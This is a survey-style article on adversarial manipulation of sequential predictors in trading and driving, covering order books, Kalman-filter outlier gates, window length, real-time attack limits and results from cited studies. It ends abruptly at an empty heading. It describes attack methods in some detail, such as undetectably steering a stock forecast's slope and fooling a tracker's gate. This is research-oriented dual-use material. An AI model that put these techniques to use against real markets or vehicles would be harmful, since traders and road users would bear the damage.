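# Adversarial manipulation of sequential predictors in finance and autonomous driving

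## Models that read a history, and the claim that this exposes them

Adversarial manipulation means deliberately altering a machine-learning model's input to make the model give a wrong output. Much of the early research concerned images, where an attacker changes a photograph slightly and a classifier that had labelled it correctly now mislabels it. Trading models and driving systems raise a somewhat different problem because they act on histories. A trading model reads a stream of orders and prices, and a driving system follows successive camera frames and the movements of the road users in them. Some studies suggest that a history gives an adversary more to exploit than a single picture does, while others suggest that the time dimension makes attacks harder.

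### Histories and snapshots

A sequential predictor is a model whose output depends on a time-ordered series of inputs, whether it forecasts, tracks or controls. *Event History Over Scale* (Schaurecker, Strand and colleagues, 2026) presents MBOFormer, a small neural network that reads the latest 128 events in an exchange's stream of orders and predicts whether the price will go up, go down or stay flat. The software in a car that works out a cyclist's speed from her position in successive camera frames is also a sequential predictor.

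A single-snapshot classifier labels one input without using earlier ones. One example is a network that labels the traffic light in a single camera image red, amber or green. Another would be a trading model that received only the orders standing at one instant and labelled the market as leaning towards buyers or sellers.

Some sequential predictors use a stretch of recent history, called the input window, for every prediction. MBOFormer's window of 128 events covers roughly half a second of trading in Apple shares, or nearly three minutes on the thinly traded European electricity market where Schaurecker and colleagues also tested it. The network carries nothing over from one decision to the next, so an event that has left the window can no longer affect the output. Other predictors keep an internal state, which is information carried from one step to the next, such as a tracked object's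 estimated speed. An input can affect that state long after it was received, with no fixed limit. Many systems combine a window with a state.

A perturbation is a change to a model's input meant to change its output. The budget is the limit on that change, in size, money, number of time steps or visibility. Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, give two examples. A hacker who uses hijacked computers to inflate a website's visitor counts can add only a limited number of false visits each day, so the budget applies to each time step. A trader who inflates past figures for natural gas by drawing on a private store has a limit on the total change, and can make the whole change on one day or spread it over several.

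Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one that assumes full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture (2025). A black-box attack assumes little or no such knowledge, though the attacker may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. Because white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, researchers study them mainly to learn the worst case. NIST also separates poisoning, which corrupts a model during training, from evasion, which alters the inputs of a finished model. These terms are used more loosely in older papers. Alfeld and colleagues put "poisoning" in their title, but their attacker edits the recent values that a fixed model reads, which is evasion under NIST's later definitions.

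### The order book

An exchange's order book is its list of outstanding offers to buy and sell, by price and size. A very small one might look like this:

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 10.02 | 300 |
| Sell | 10.01 | 200 |
| Buy | 9.99 | 500 |

*Deep Learning Models Meet Financial Data Modalities* (2025) sets out the usual terms. Here, the best ask is 10.01, the best bid is 9.99, the spread is the 0.02 gap between them, and the mid-price is the halfway point, 10.00. Short-term trading models generally try to forecast the mid-price. All three lines are limit orders, which wait in the book for someone to accept them. A market order trades at once at the best available price.

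If a trader now adds a limit order to buy 100 shares at 10.00, the best bid rises to 10.00 and the mid-price to 10.005, although no shares have traded. If the trader cancels a moment later, the book returns to the three lines above. A model that receives only the current book then has no record of the order, while one that reads the stream of events has two new entries in its window, the order and its cancellation.

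How much of this a model receives depends on the input its designers choose. DeepLOB, an older network that later work often uses for comparison, takes the 100 most recent states of the book. *Painting the market* (2025) describes this input as a kind of image, with a row for each update and 40 columns for the prices and volumes at the ten best levels on each side, or 4,000 numbers per prediction. Schaurecker and colleagues point out that such snapshots omit the identity, timing and order of the events between them, which is why MBOFormer uses the raw messages instead.

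### From detection to the steering wheel

Driving software has traditionally divided its work into stages, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes in order. Cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser) supply the raw data. A localization module works out where the car is on a map. Perception finds the objects around the car and estimates their positions and speeds. Trajectory prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds, and planning chooses a path for the car. A control layer then turns the path into steering, throttle and braking.

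In the open-source driving stack documented in Autoware's *Perception Component Reference Implementation Design*, history enters between detection and prediction. The detector processes each frame separately, and a tracker then links the detections across frames. If a pedestrian is 3 metres from the kerb in one frame and 2.9 metres from it a tenth of a second later, the tracker treats the two detections as one person walking at a metre a second. The predictor puts her at the kerb in about three seconds, and the planner slows the car. A single frame would have given her position and at best a hint of her speed. History can also support detection. When Autoware's detector suddenly returns nothing, another component uses the tracker's output to keep the object in place.

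Each stage usually passes on a short description, such as position, velocity and acceleration, and drops the rest. If the tracker produces a wrong velocity, the planner receives it without the images that might have revealed the error. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), which proposes a more integrated design, argues that modular systems have yet to demonstrate a practical way to stop errors accumulating from stage to stage in real time.

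Newer systems merge some or all of the stages but still depend on history. Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, from 2024, replaced the whole chain with a single neural network, and Nebot and Berrio Perez describe current large driving models as reasoning over several seconds of driving history. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a partly merged system, in which a model fuses camera, lidar and radar inputs over time, predicts what other road users will do and generates a trajectory. A separate validation layer on the vehicle then checks the trajectory.

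### The Kalman filter and its outlier test

A tracker or localization module has to estimate a changing quantity by weighing a prediction against each new sensor measurement. The standard method for this is the Kalman filter. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) counted 18 papers on localization from several sensors at leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019, 14 of which used some version of the filter.

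For each quantity, the filter keeps an estimate and a variance, which expresses how uncertain the estimate is. For example, a car's estimated position along a road might be 100 metres, with a variance of 3, and its motion sensors might give a speed of 10 metres a second.

The predict step moves the position estimate forward one second, to 110 metres. The variance grows, say from 3 to 4, because motion sensors are slightly inaccurate.

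The update step brings in a measurement. A GPS receiver reports 114 metres, with a variance of 12. The residual is the difference between the measurement and what the model predicted for it, here 114 − 110 = 4 metres. The filter adds only a fraction of the residual to its prediction, and that fraction, the Kalman gain, depends on the two variances:

gain = predicted variance ÷ (predicted variance + measurement variance) = 4 ÷ (4 + 12) = 0.25

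new estimate = 110 + 0.25 × 4 = 111 metres

new variance = (1 − 0.25) × 4 = 3

The next prediction starts from 111. A more precise sensor, or a less certain prediction, would have raised the gain and pulled the estimate closer to 114.

Real sensors sometimes produce wild readings, so most filters run a test before the update. The chi-squared test squares the residual and divides it by the sum of the two variances. The reading of 114 metres gives 16 ÷ 16 = 1. Shen and colleagues note that the usual threshold is 3.841. If the filter's assumptions hold, genuine measurements of a single quantity should exceed it about one time in twenty. A reading of 120 metres would give 100 ÷ 16 = 6.25, and the filter would discard it or admit only part of it. The ROS Index page for *autoware_ekf_localizer* describes the same kind of gate in working software, where the filter skips the update when a measurement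 lies too far from the prediction.

The test checks only whether a measurement is surprising, so in this example any reading within about 7.8 metres of the prediction passes, whether its error comes from the weather or from an adversary.

### Where the subject began

Attacks on sequential models grew out of attacks on image classifiers. In April 2016, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University and the US Army Research Laboratory extended the idea to recurrent neural networks, which pass a state from each time step to the next. To show what was at stake, they opened *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* by noting that people were using machine learning to guide autonomous vehicles and predict financial markets.

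In the image attacks, the attacker used calculus to compute how strongly the output responded to each input value, then changed the values that mattered most. This method is harder to use on a recurrent network because the network's state depends on its own previous state, and the ordinary chain rule does not apply directly to such a loop. Papernot and colleagues removed the loop by unfolding the network into a chain with one copy per time step. The attacker can then compute the Jacobian, a table of how much each step of the output responds to each step of the input. To change one output step without changing the others, the attacker looks for input steps that have a large effect on that output and little effect on the rest.

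They ran two experiments, both white-box. The first attacked a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. By replacing an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words, they made it misclassify all 2,000 of its training reviews. In one review, replacing the opening "I" with "Excellent" was enough, giving "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night." The edit is noticeable, and they left more natural-sounding sequences to future work. The second experiment used artificial number sequences ten steps long. Large changes at steps 4 and 6 of one input altered the output at steps 5 and 8, as intended. They illustrated only this case and left measurements to future work as well.

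The paper that mentioned vehicles and markets tested neither. It showed that recurrent networks are also vulnerable, but it did not compare them with image classifiers, so it did not show that they are more vulnerable.

The market research began two months earlier, with a paper by Alfeld and colleagues on linear autoregressive models, which forecast each value as a weighted sum of the preceding ones. Their running example uses weights of 0.5 for the previous day and −0.6 for the day before that. With Monday at 1 and Tuesday at 2, the forecasts for Wednesday, Thursday and Friday are 0.4, −1 and −0.74. If an attacker raises Tuesday to 2.5, they become 0.65, −1.175 and about −0.98. The one false value changes all three forecasts because the model feeds each forecast into the next. Alfeld and colleagues then applied the method to real natural-gas prices.

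Adversarial research on forecasting remains a smaller field than its counterpart on images. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes it as recent and limited by comparison. *INTARG* (2026), which designs attacks for forecasters running in real time, also traces this research back to image classification.

### The claim in five premises

The claim is that a sequential predictor has a larger attack surface than a single-snapshot classifier, and that this makes manipulation easier or more damaging. An attack surface is all the inputs, moments and channels through which an adversary can affect a system. The claim depends on five premises.

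1. A history offers more values to alter. DeepLOB's window holds 100 times as many numbers as one state of the order book. Whether an attacker can reach all of them, and whether reaching more of them helps, are separate matters.

2. A corruption can persist in the model's memory. If the GPS reading of 114 metres in the example above was false and the car was really at 110, the filter is now a metre off, and each accurate reading that follows removes only a quarter of the remaining error. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn an internal simulation of their surroundings, reports that errors planted early in an episode can affect decisions after the attack has stopped. In driving, the best-known version is tracker hijacking, where a few false frames send a tracked object off on a false course.

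3. The attacker can choose moments and plan ahead. An attack on one image has no timing within the input. Chen and Zhu (2019), in *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, treat an attack on a forecaster as a steering problem: the attacker nudges the environment as it evolves so that the forecasts follow a chosen path at the least cost.

4. Ordinary acts can serve as perturbations, and reactions to them feed back. A trader needs no access to a rival's computer to put an order into its input, because the exchange delivers it. Spoofing, the placing of orders with the intent to cancel them before they are executed, relies on this. A driver can likewise brake or swerve in front of an autonomous car. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of security in financial AI, stress that adversaries in finance often work through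 such legitimate channels, and that these systems keep reusing model outputs as later inputs, so a small effect can grow.

5. Manipulation is hard to tell from natural change. Prices jump and pedestrians change direction for innocent reasons. Zeng and colleagues cite attacks that produce slow drift without setting off immediate alarms. The premise has its doubters, though. *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (2025) starts from the observation that standard attacks leave conspicuous marks on a time series, and sets out to design one that does not.

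These reasons add to one another more than they depend on one another. Someone could reject the first and still hold that memory and feedback make histories dangerous. The fifth matters more than its place in the list suggests, because a defender who can reliably spot a false history can refuse to act on it.

### Two objections

One objection is that time constrains the attacker. Someone who edits a stored image can try thousands of versions before choosing one, whereas an attacker on a live stream must commit to each change before the next value arrives. Alfeld and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the whole history, and acknowledged that one who must fix Monday's change before knowing Tuesday's value can do no better and is generally weaker. Consecutive input windows also overlap, so a false value in one has to reappear in the next. According to *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations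 for Time Series Forecasting*, existing attacks on forecasters mostly ignore this and compute a new perturbation for every window. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech recognition, also found that successful perturbations were harder to compute because all time steps had to be considered at once.

The other objection is that a history gives the defender redundancy. The model weighs one false frame against several true ones, and *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection* (2022) concluded that a longer run of frames made a car's object detector more robust as well as more accurate. A history also allows temporal consistency checks, such as the simple chi-squared test, which test whether successive inputs fit together as one physical or economic process. Such a check can catch a forged position that looks plausible by itself but implies that a pedestrian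 covered four metres in a tenth of a second.

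## Whether a longer history makes a model easier to fool

A longer history helps an attacker only if altering the extra values moves the output further. A linear forecaster is simple enough to show when that happens.

### The arithmetic of a longer window

A linear forecaster's output is a weighted sum of the last T values:

forecast = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_T x_T

Suppose that an attacker may move each value by at most e, up or down. The most damaging choice is to raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one, so that all the changes push the forecast the same way. The forecast then moves by

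e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_T|)

The two-day model of Alfeld and colleagues has weights of 0.5 and −0.6, whose absolute values sum to 1.1. An attacker who can shift each day's value by 0.1 can therefore shift the next forecast by 0.11.

The length of the window matters only if it changes this sum. If every weight is 1/T, the forecast is a plain average and the sum is 1, so the attacker can move the forecast by at most e whether the window holds one value or 100.

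If each weight is 1/√T, where T is the number of past values, a longer history gives the attacker more influence. With one value the weight is 1, but with 100 values each weight is 0.1 and the sum is 10, so the attacker can move the forecast ten times as far. Engineers usually start training a neural network with random weights of about this size because random errors in the inputs then partly cancel, which keeps the output equally noisy however many inputs there are. An attacker's changes don't cancel because they all push the forecast the same way.

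The growth disappears again if the limit applies to the whole perturbation. A common choice is a cap on its Euclidean size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With a cap of e and 100 weights of 0.1, the attacker does best by changing every value by e/10. Each change moves the forecast by e/100, so together they move it by e.

| Weights | Limit on the attacker | Largest movement, T = 1 | Largest movement, T = 100 |
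|---|---|---|---|
| 1/T | e for each value | e | e |
| 1/√T | e for each value | e | 10e |
| 1/√T | e for the whole perturbation (Euclidean) | e | e |

These figures apply to an attacker who can alter every value in the window. An attacker who can alter only k of the T values, each by at most e, can move the forecast by up to e times the sum of the k largest absolute weights. With weights of 1/√T, a longer window reduces the effect of a fixed number of alterations. Ten alterations can move the forecast by e in a window of 100 values, but by only e/2 in a window of 400.

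*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar rule for image classifiers. The attack could alter only a random k of each image's T values, and its success depended on the budget multiplied by (k/T)^(1/q). When the limit applies to each value, q is 1, so an attacker who can alter a tenth of the values needs ten times the budget to do equally well. Under a Euclidean limit, q is 2 and the attacker needs about 3.2 times the budget. In practice, success dropped sharply only when the attacker could alter fewer than about 10% of the values.

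An attacker who picks the right values to change can do more damage than one who changes a random subset. The attack in *INTARG*, a recent forecasting paper, alters the input only when the model is confident and the expected error is large. It raised prediction error up to 2.42-fold while changing fewer than 10% of time steps.

### Is the size of the input to blame?

For small changes to its inputs, a neural network behaves almost like a linear model, with the gradient, which lists how strongly the output responds to each input, in place of the weights. Using this approximation, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) proved in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that in the usual kinds of feedforward network, before training, vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of inputs. An earlier analysis had predicted growth in direct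 proportion, but they pointed out that it ignored how the weights shrink as the number of inputs grows.

They tested whether training would undo this effect. They enlarged the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, from 32 pixels a side to as many as 256 by copying pixels, and trained separate networks for each size. The networks were equally accurate at every size, but their gradients still grew with the square root of the number of inputs, and their vulnerability rose too. Heavy adversarial training, which means training on attacked examples, eventually stopped the growth, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

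Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, ran much the same experiment on handwritten digits but reached a different conclusion. Ordinary training again left classifiers of enlarged images far easier to fool. However, the researchers proved that enlargement does not change the best robustness any classifier could achieve. Doubling the width of the images doubles both their Euclidean size and the size of the perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier.

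Shafahi and colleagues attributed classifiers' vulnerability to the complexity of the data. Images of digits enlarged to 56 pixels a side have 3,136 values and CIFAR-10 photographs have 3,072, yet the classifiers of photographs were much easier to fool, even after adversarial training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues thought the data might not be the cause. They argued that higher resolution should help a classifier, so researchers should look for the fault in the networks.

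The two papers disagree less than it seems. Both found that copying pixels made ordinarily trained networks easier to fool, and that adversarial training largely removed the effect. Neither tested time series, but the example of a forecaster with two inputs shows how the same effect could occur there.

Suppose a data feed delivers the same price twice. On unaltered data, a model that weights the two copies 0.5 and 0.5 gives the same forecast as one that weights them 3.5 and −2.5, because each pair of weights adds up to 1. An attacker who can move each copy by up to e can shift the first model's forecast by at most e, but can shift the second's by 6e by raising one copy and lowering the other. Training that rewards only accuracy on unaltered data does not distinguish between the two models, whereas adversarial training penalises the second.

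Much of a history is nearly duplicated, because a price or a pedestrian's position barely changes from one instant to the next. Lengthening the history by sampling more often is therefore like enlarging an image. Reaching further back may add new information, as a higher-resolution photograph does, and the image results for that case are more encouraging. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks balanced accuracy and robustness better on true high-resolution photographs at full size than on shrunken versions.

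### Four frames of driving video

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection* comes closest to a direct test on a driving model. Its detector reads four camera frames and marks the cars in the last one. The white-box attack used a universal perturbation, a single precomputed noise pattern that works on many inputs. On the KITTI driving dataset, adding noise to all four frames cut average precision, a score that reflects both missed and false detections, from 74.82% to 2.08%.

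The researchers then attacked parts of the sequence. Attacking the frames just before the current one did the most damage, much more than attacking only the current frame, where the detector has to find the cars. The oldest frame mattered least, and noise designed for it alone still left precision at 58.46%. The most damaging attack on part of the sequence cut precision to 2.74%, almost as low as an attack on all four frames. In terms of the linear forecaster, the weights are very unequal, and an attacker who can change the inputs with the largest weights gains little from changing the rest.

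The study has little evidence for its conclusion that a longer history makes the detector more robust. On a second dataset, nuScenes, precision without any attack was 73.20% with four frames, 63.12% with three and 52.18% with two, so the longer window clearly made a better detector. But the study gives no scores under attack for the shorter windows, and its remark that attack strength "decreases correspondingly" as the number of frames falls would, if read literally, mean that a longer history makes the detector easier to fool. The study also did not test why a longer history might help. The most likely reason is that true frames dilute false ones, which can help only if the attacker misses some frames.

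Training made a much larger difference. The noise attack reduced the four-frame nuScenes detector's score to 0.15%. After adversarial training with weaker noise, the detector scored 72.24% on clean input and 68.19% under the same attack. However, a patch covering about 1% of the image still reduced the retrained detector's score to 3.51%, and noise computed for one sequence could still hide every car from a retrained model.

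### Forecasters under attack

Time-series foundation models are large networks trained on data from many fields so that they can forecast an unfamiliar series without further training. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six of these models on eight datasets, including electricity use, road traffic, weather and retail sales. Each model read 128 past values. The attacker could alter between 25% and 100% of these values, and the limit on each change ranged from 25% to 100% of the input's variance.

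The table gives the added error as a multiple of the model's normal error, averaged over the budgets, from the least affected dataset to the most affected. A value of 1 means the error doubled.

| Model | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.59 to 48.79 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
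| TabPFN-TS | not tested | 0.52 to 2.50 |
| Chronos | not tested | 0.05 to 1.11 |

All six models had windows of the same length, so length cannot explain why TimesFM did so much worse than UniTS. Zhang and colleagues suggest that UniTS benefited from training on several tasks at once. They also suspect that TimeMoE's white-box figures are low because its design disrupts the gradients the attack relies on. Consistent with this, the black-box attack hurt TimeMoE more.

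Extending the window from 128 values to 512 made forecasts more accurate on clean data, but raised the error under white-box attack more than sevenfold. This is the strongest evidence that a longer history makes a model easier to fool, but the attacker could alter half of the window, so the number of altered values also rose, from 64 to 256. The limit on each change depended on the variance of the window, which may have grown too. An attacker limited to 64 alterations might have gained much less. Still, the increase is larger than the linear forecaster would suggest, since with weights of 1/√T, a window four times as long would only double the movement in the forecast.

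As in the video study, the most recent inputs tended to be the most sensitive.

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested much smaller perturbations, limited to 2% of each dataset's mean. The black-box attack targeted language models adapted to forecast numerical series, along with TimeGPT, a large model built for time series. Every model read 96 values and predicted the next 48. The five datasets covered electricity transformers (two sets), Istanbul traffic, weather and exchange rates.

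The attack's effect varied widely. On the Istanbul traffic data, it raised GPT-4's mean absolute error by 56%, from 0.779 to 1.214, while random noise of the same size raised it by 11%. TimeGPT's error rose by 51% on exchange rates but by only 3% on one of the transformer datasets. Liu and colleagues also tested two smaller forecasters that are not language models, whose errors on exchange rates rose by 18% and 5%. Although the language models in this test are several generations old, the comparison again shows how much models with equally long windows can differ.

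A longer window also has a drawback for a black-box attacker, who must find out by trial which changes matter. Testing each value once upwards and once downwards takes 256 queries for a window of 128 values and 1,024 for a window of 512. The attacker can avoid this by changing many values together in a pattern. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, short ripples spread over neighbouring values worked better than changes to single points.

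One can write any series as a sum of slow and fast waves. The attack in *TSFAdv* (2026) concentrates on the waves to which forecasters respond most strongly, changing their height and timing. It needs far fewer queries than earlier methods. With 200 queries, on seven kinds of forecaster, its median gains were 38.78% on a measure of distortion in the forecast's shape and 26.47% on a measure of error in its slope. These are gains in the attack's performance, not increases in forecast error.

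### Changing the slope of a stock forecast

Traders often care most about whether a price will rise or fall, which average error can miss. In *Targeted Manipulation*, Luszczynski (2025) designed attacks on the slope of a forecast. The attacked model was N-HiTS, a neural forecaster trained on the daily prices of 360 S&P 500 companies. It takes 100 days of prices and predicts the next 20. For each of 72 other companies, Luszczynski combined overlapping forecasts into one line covering 200 days. The attacker had white-box access and could move each day's price by up to 2% of that stock's median price.

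The simpler version of the attack targets the slope between the two ends of the line:

slope = (last forecast − first forecast) ÷ number of days

The attack computes how each past price affects this slope, shifts every price in the direction that steepens it, and repeats the process while staying within the 2% limit. This doubled the average slope from 0.0337 to 0.0676 dollars a day, so a predicted rise of about $6.70 over 200 days became about $13.50. The mean absolute error rose only slightly, from 2.15 to 2.26. By contrast, an attack designed only to maximize the error raised it to 3.38 and left the slope almost unchanged, at 0.0348.

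Even with a limit of 0.5%, the attack steepened the slope by 30%. Someone who monitored only the model's average error would have noticed very little, and a neural network that Luszczynski trained to recognise the altered prices was right 52% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. Error figures like those in the previous tests can therefore understate what an attacker achieves. The experiment covered a single forecaster and did not vary its window, so it cannot show how much the length of the history contributed.

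### Reaching a forecast through related series

Many forecasting models take several series at once, so the input grows with the number of series as well as the length of the history. A model that takes 100 days of prices for 50 companies has 5,000 inputs, and for any one company, 4,900 of them come from the other 49.

Suppose a model forecasts company A's price as 0.5 times A's latest price, plus 0.3 times B's and 0.2 times C's, because the three have tended to move together. An attacker who raises B and C by $2 each raises the forecast for A by $1 without changing A's own price, because the model applies the same weights to a manufactured rise as to a genuine one.

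Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, turned this into an attack on neural forecasters. The attacker could not change the target series, could change only a few others, and had to keep each change below a limit to avoid outlier tests. Their method computes the most damaging changes to all the permitted series, then keeps only the changes to the few series with the largest total change. In one demonstration, changing series 5 moved the forecast for series 1 far from the true value. They also built a version that chooses the altered series partly at random, to make the attack harder to detect.

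Their motivating example was a stock market in which the attacker trades in other companies' shares to mislead a forecast about the target company. They did not try this in a real market, where moving several prices would cost money. The attack weakens the obvious defence of checking the target's own history, because every value in that history is genuine.

### When length helps the attacker

A longer window helps an attacker most when each value has its own limit and the attacker can change most of the values, especially if the model has had no adversarial training. The hacker in Alfeld and colleagues' example is in this position. He has a fresh budget of false visits each day, so a longer history lets him add more of them in total.

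A gas trader with a single budget for all the days together can best fool a linear forecaster by using the whole budget on the day with the largest weight. A longer history then makes the forecaster easier to fool only if it includes a day with an even larger weight.

Many attackers in markets and on roads are closer to the gas trader. Misleading orders tie up money and may execute, and a live attacker cannot change values that the model has already received. The size of the window is therefore a poor guide to the danger, and the first premise is weak on its own. However, these limits may hinder attackers less than the arithmetic suggests, because the most influential inputs in both the video detector and the foundation models were generally recent ones, which a live attacker has the best chance of reaching.

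## What an attacker working in real time cannot do

Many published attacks on forecasters edit a finished recording, but an attacker on a live market or road has less freedom. Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil, in *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*, list three limits:

- Input windows overlap, so a change made at one moment appears in every window that contains that moment.
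- The attacker cannot change values that the model has already received.
- The attacker does not know what the next values will be.

Their study comes from telecommunications, but its method is relevant to markets and vehicles. The limits apply to any model that reads a live stream. They are also the strongest objection to the premise that a history gives an attacker more values to alter, since the attacker cannot change most of those values at any given time.

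### One change for each moment

Suppose a model reads three days of data and forecasts the next day:

forecast = 0.2 × oldest value − 0.3 × middle value + 0.6 × newest value

An attacker wants to raise every forecast and may move each day's value by up to 1. Wednesday's value appears in three windows.

| Window | Forecast for | Weight on Wednesday | Change to Wednesday that raises the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
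| Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday | Thursday | 0.6 | +1 |
| Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday | Friday | −0.3 | −1 |
| Wednesday, Thursday, Friday | Saturday | 0.2 | +1 |

An attacker who edits each window as a separate recording can make all three changes and raise every forecast by 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.1. A live attacker has to pick one value for Wednesday. Over a long series, the live attacker does best on average by raising every day by 1, which raises each forecast by only 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.5. If all the weights were positive, raising Wednesday would raise every forecast that uses it, and the live attacker could do just as well as the one who edits each window separately.

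An attacker working in real time cannot change past values, so altering the model's whole window takes time. If the attack begins on Wednesday, the values for Monday and Tuesday are already in the window, so Thursday's forecast can rise by at most 0.6. The attacker can alter the whole window only after three days, or after 512 steps if the window holds 512 values. In Zhang and colleagues' long-window test, the attacker could alter 256 values, which would take a live attacker at least 256 time steps.

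Not knowing the future doesn't hinder the attacker in this example, because the weights stay the same whatever the data. It matters more against a neural network, whose response to one input depends on the others. It also matters to an attacker who wants the largest possible error, since raising a forecast that was going to be too low makes it more accurate.

### Temporally unified perturbations

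*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, from February 2026, deals with the overlap. It calls a perturbation temporally unified if each moment receives the same change in every window that contains it. In its main tests, the models read 96 values and predicted the next 96, and the attacker could change each value by up to 10%. The attack has four steps:

1. For every window, compute how strongly the forecast error responds to each input.
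2. For each moment, add up these responses across all the windows that contain it.
3. Move the value a small step in the direction of the total.
4. Repeat, ten times in all, keeping some of the previous direction each time and never exceeding the 10% limit.

The same idea settles the conflict over Wednesday. The three weights add up to 0.5, which is positive, so the attacker raises the value.

In white-box tests on four forecasters, the attack raised mean squared error by an average of 10.9% on electricity transformer data, 25.7% on electricity consumption and 9.5% on road traffic. The researchers also adapted older attacks to the same rule by randomly picking one of the conflicting changes for each moment. The best of these raised error by an average of 6.4%, 8.4% and 3.1% on the same three datasets.

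In a further test on the traffic data, a simple one-step attack raised the error of a forecaster called TimesNet by 85.9% when it could edit each window separately, but by only 3.8% when it had to make the same change to a given moment in every window. The strongest attack without this rule raised the error by 105.3%, compared with 15.5% for the new method under the rule. For this model and dataset, the overlap between windows alone removed about six-sevenths of the effect.

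Even the 15.5% overstates what a live attacker could achieve. The method accounts for the overlap between windows, but it uses information the attacker would not yet have. When it adds up the responses for Wednesday, it includes windows that will not exist until later in the week, and it measures the error against the true future values.

The study also tested one forecaster with windows of 48 to 120 values. Error under attack fell as the window grew, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. Part of the fall may come from better forecasting, because these figures are total errors, not the increases caused by the attack.

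### Guessing what comes next

Researchers working on speech recognition addressed the problem of unknown future input several years earlier. In *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2019) gave trading systems as one example of the problem but ran their experiment on spoken commands. They described a trade-off in which an attacker who waits longer sees more of the input but can alter less of it.

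Gong and colleagues attacked a model that recognised ten commands, such as "stop" and "go", in one-second recordings. The attacker could add five bursts of noise, each a hundredth of a second long, and had to choose when. An offline program first searched each complete recording for the five most damaging moments. They then trained a recurrent network to predict the program's choices from only the part of the recording heard so far. In a live attack, the network keeps revising its predictions and emits a burst as soon as a predicted moment arrives. In one example, it had used three of its five bursts before its predictions settled.

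The offline program changed the model's answer in up to 90.5% of cases, and the live network did so in up to 43.5%. The live network's lack of access to future audio explains only part of this gap. Its bursts missed the program's chosen moments by 0.1135 seconds on average, but its predictions were still off by 0.1091 seconds after it had received the whole recording. Most of the error came from the network imitating the program imperfectly, which a better network might reduce.

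Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021) came closer to offline performance in *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, which aimed to protect conversations from eavesdropping software. They trained a network to cause transcription errors directly rather than imitate an offline program. The network takes the last two seconds of speech and produces quiet noise to play over the next half-second. Because the next words are unknown, training favours noise that would disrupt many possible continuations.

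In white-box tests on a recogniser called DeepSpeech, all at the same volume, the word error rates were:

| Noise | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 11.3% |
| Computed for speech already heard, then played over later speech | 20.5% |
| Predicted by the network for the coming speech | 80.2% |
| Computed offline from the complete recording | 100.9% |

The word error rate can exceed 100% because it counts words that the recogniser inserts. The attack depended on speed as well as prediction, and the standard method was too slow for a live conversation, taking at least 3.13 seconds to compute noise for two seconds of speech. The trained network took 0.014 seconds. Its noise was less effective on a recogniser it had not trained against, raising the word error rate from 3.8% to 28.0%.

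Miermont and colleagues brought all three limits into forecasting. Their target model reads the last six measurements of mobile traffic in one small area of Milan, taken ten minutes apart, and forecasts how much network capacity the area will need next. At each new measurement, the attacker:

1. estimates the next traffic value with a separate forecasting model;
2. queries the target model three times, with the current value unchanged, raised by a fixed amount and lowered by the same amount;
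3. scores the three forecasts against the estimate, using a measure of what forecasting errors cost the network operator;
4. makes whichever change has the highest expected cost, or no change if neither would do harm.

The attacker never goes back to change an earlier value, and each altered value stays in the window for six forecasts. The attack is black-box, but the attacker must be able to observe the traffic and query the model or a substitute.

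The cost measure penalises a shortage of capacity much more heavily than a small surplus. With changes equal to 10% of peak traffic and fairly accurate estimates of the next value, the attack raised the average cost from 0.13 to 0.31, about 2.4-fold, and the share of forecasts that fell short of demand from 2.9% to 10.5%. An attacker who knew the true next value would have raised the cost 3.1-fold, so the attack using estimates produced about two-thirds of that increase. On a second dataset, the same attack raised the cost from 0.13 to only 0.23, mainly because the forecasts there already left more spare capacity.

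Miermont and colleagues simulated the attacker's forecasting model, rather than building one, by adding random errors to the true future values. These errors averaged zero, which real forecasting errors may not, so the researchers treat the results as an upper bound for a forecaster of that accuracy.

### Choosing when to attack

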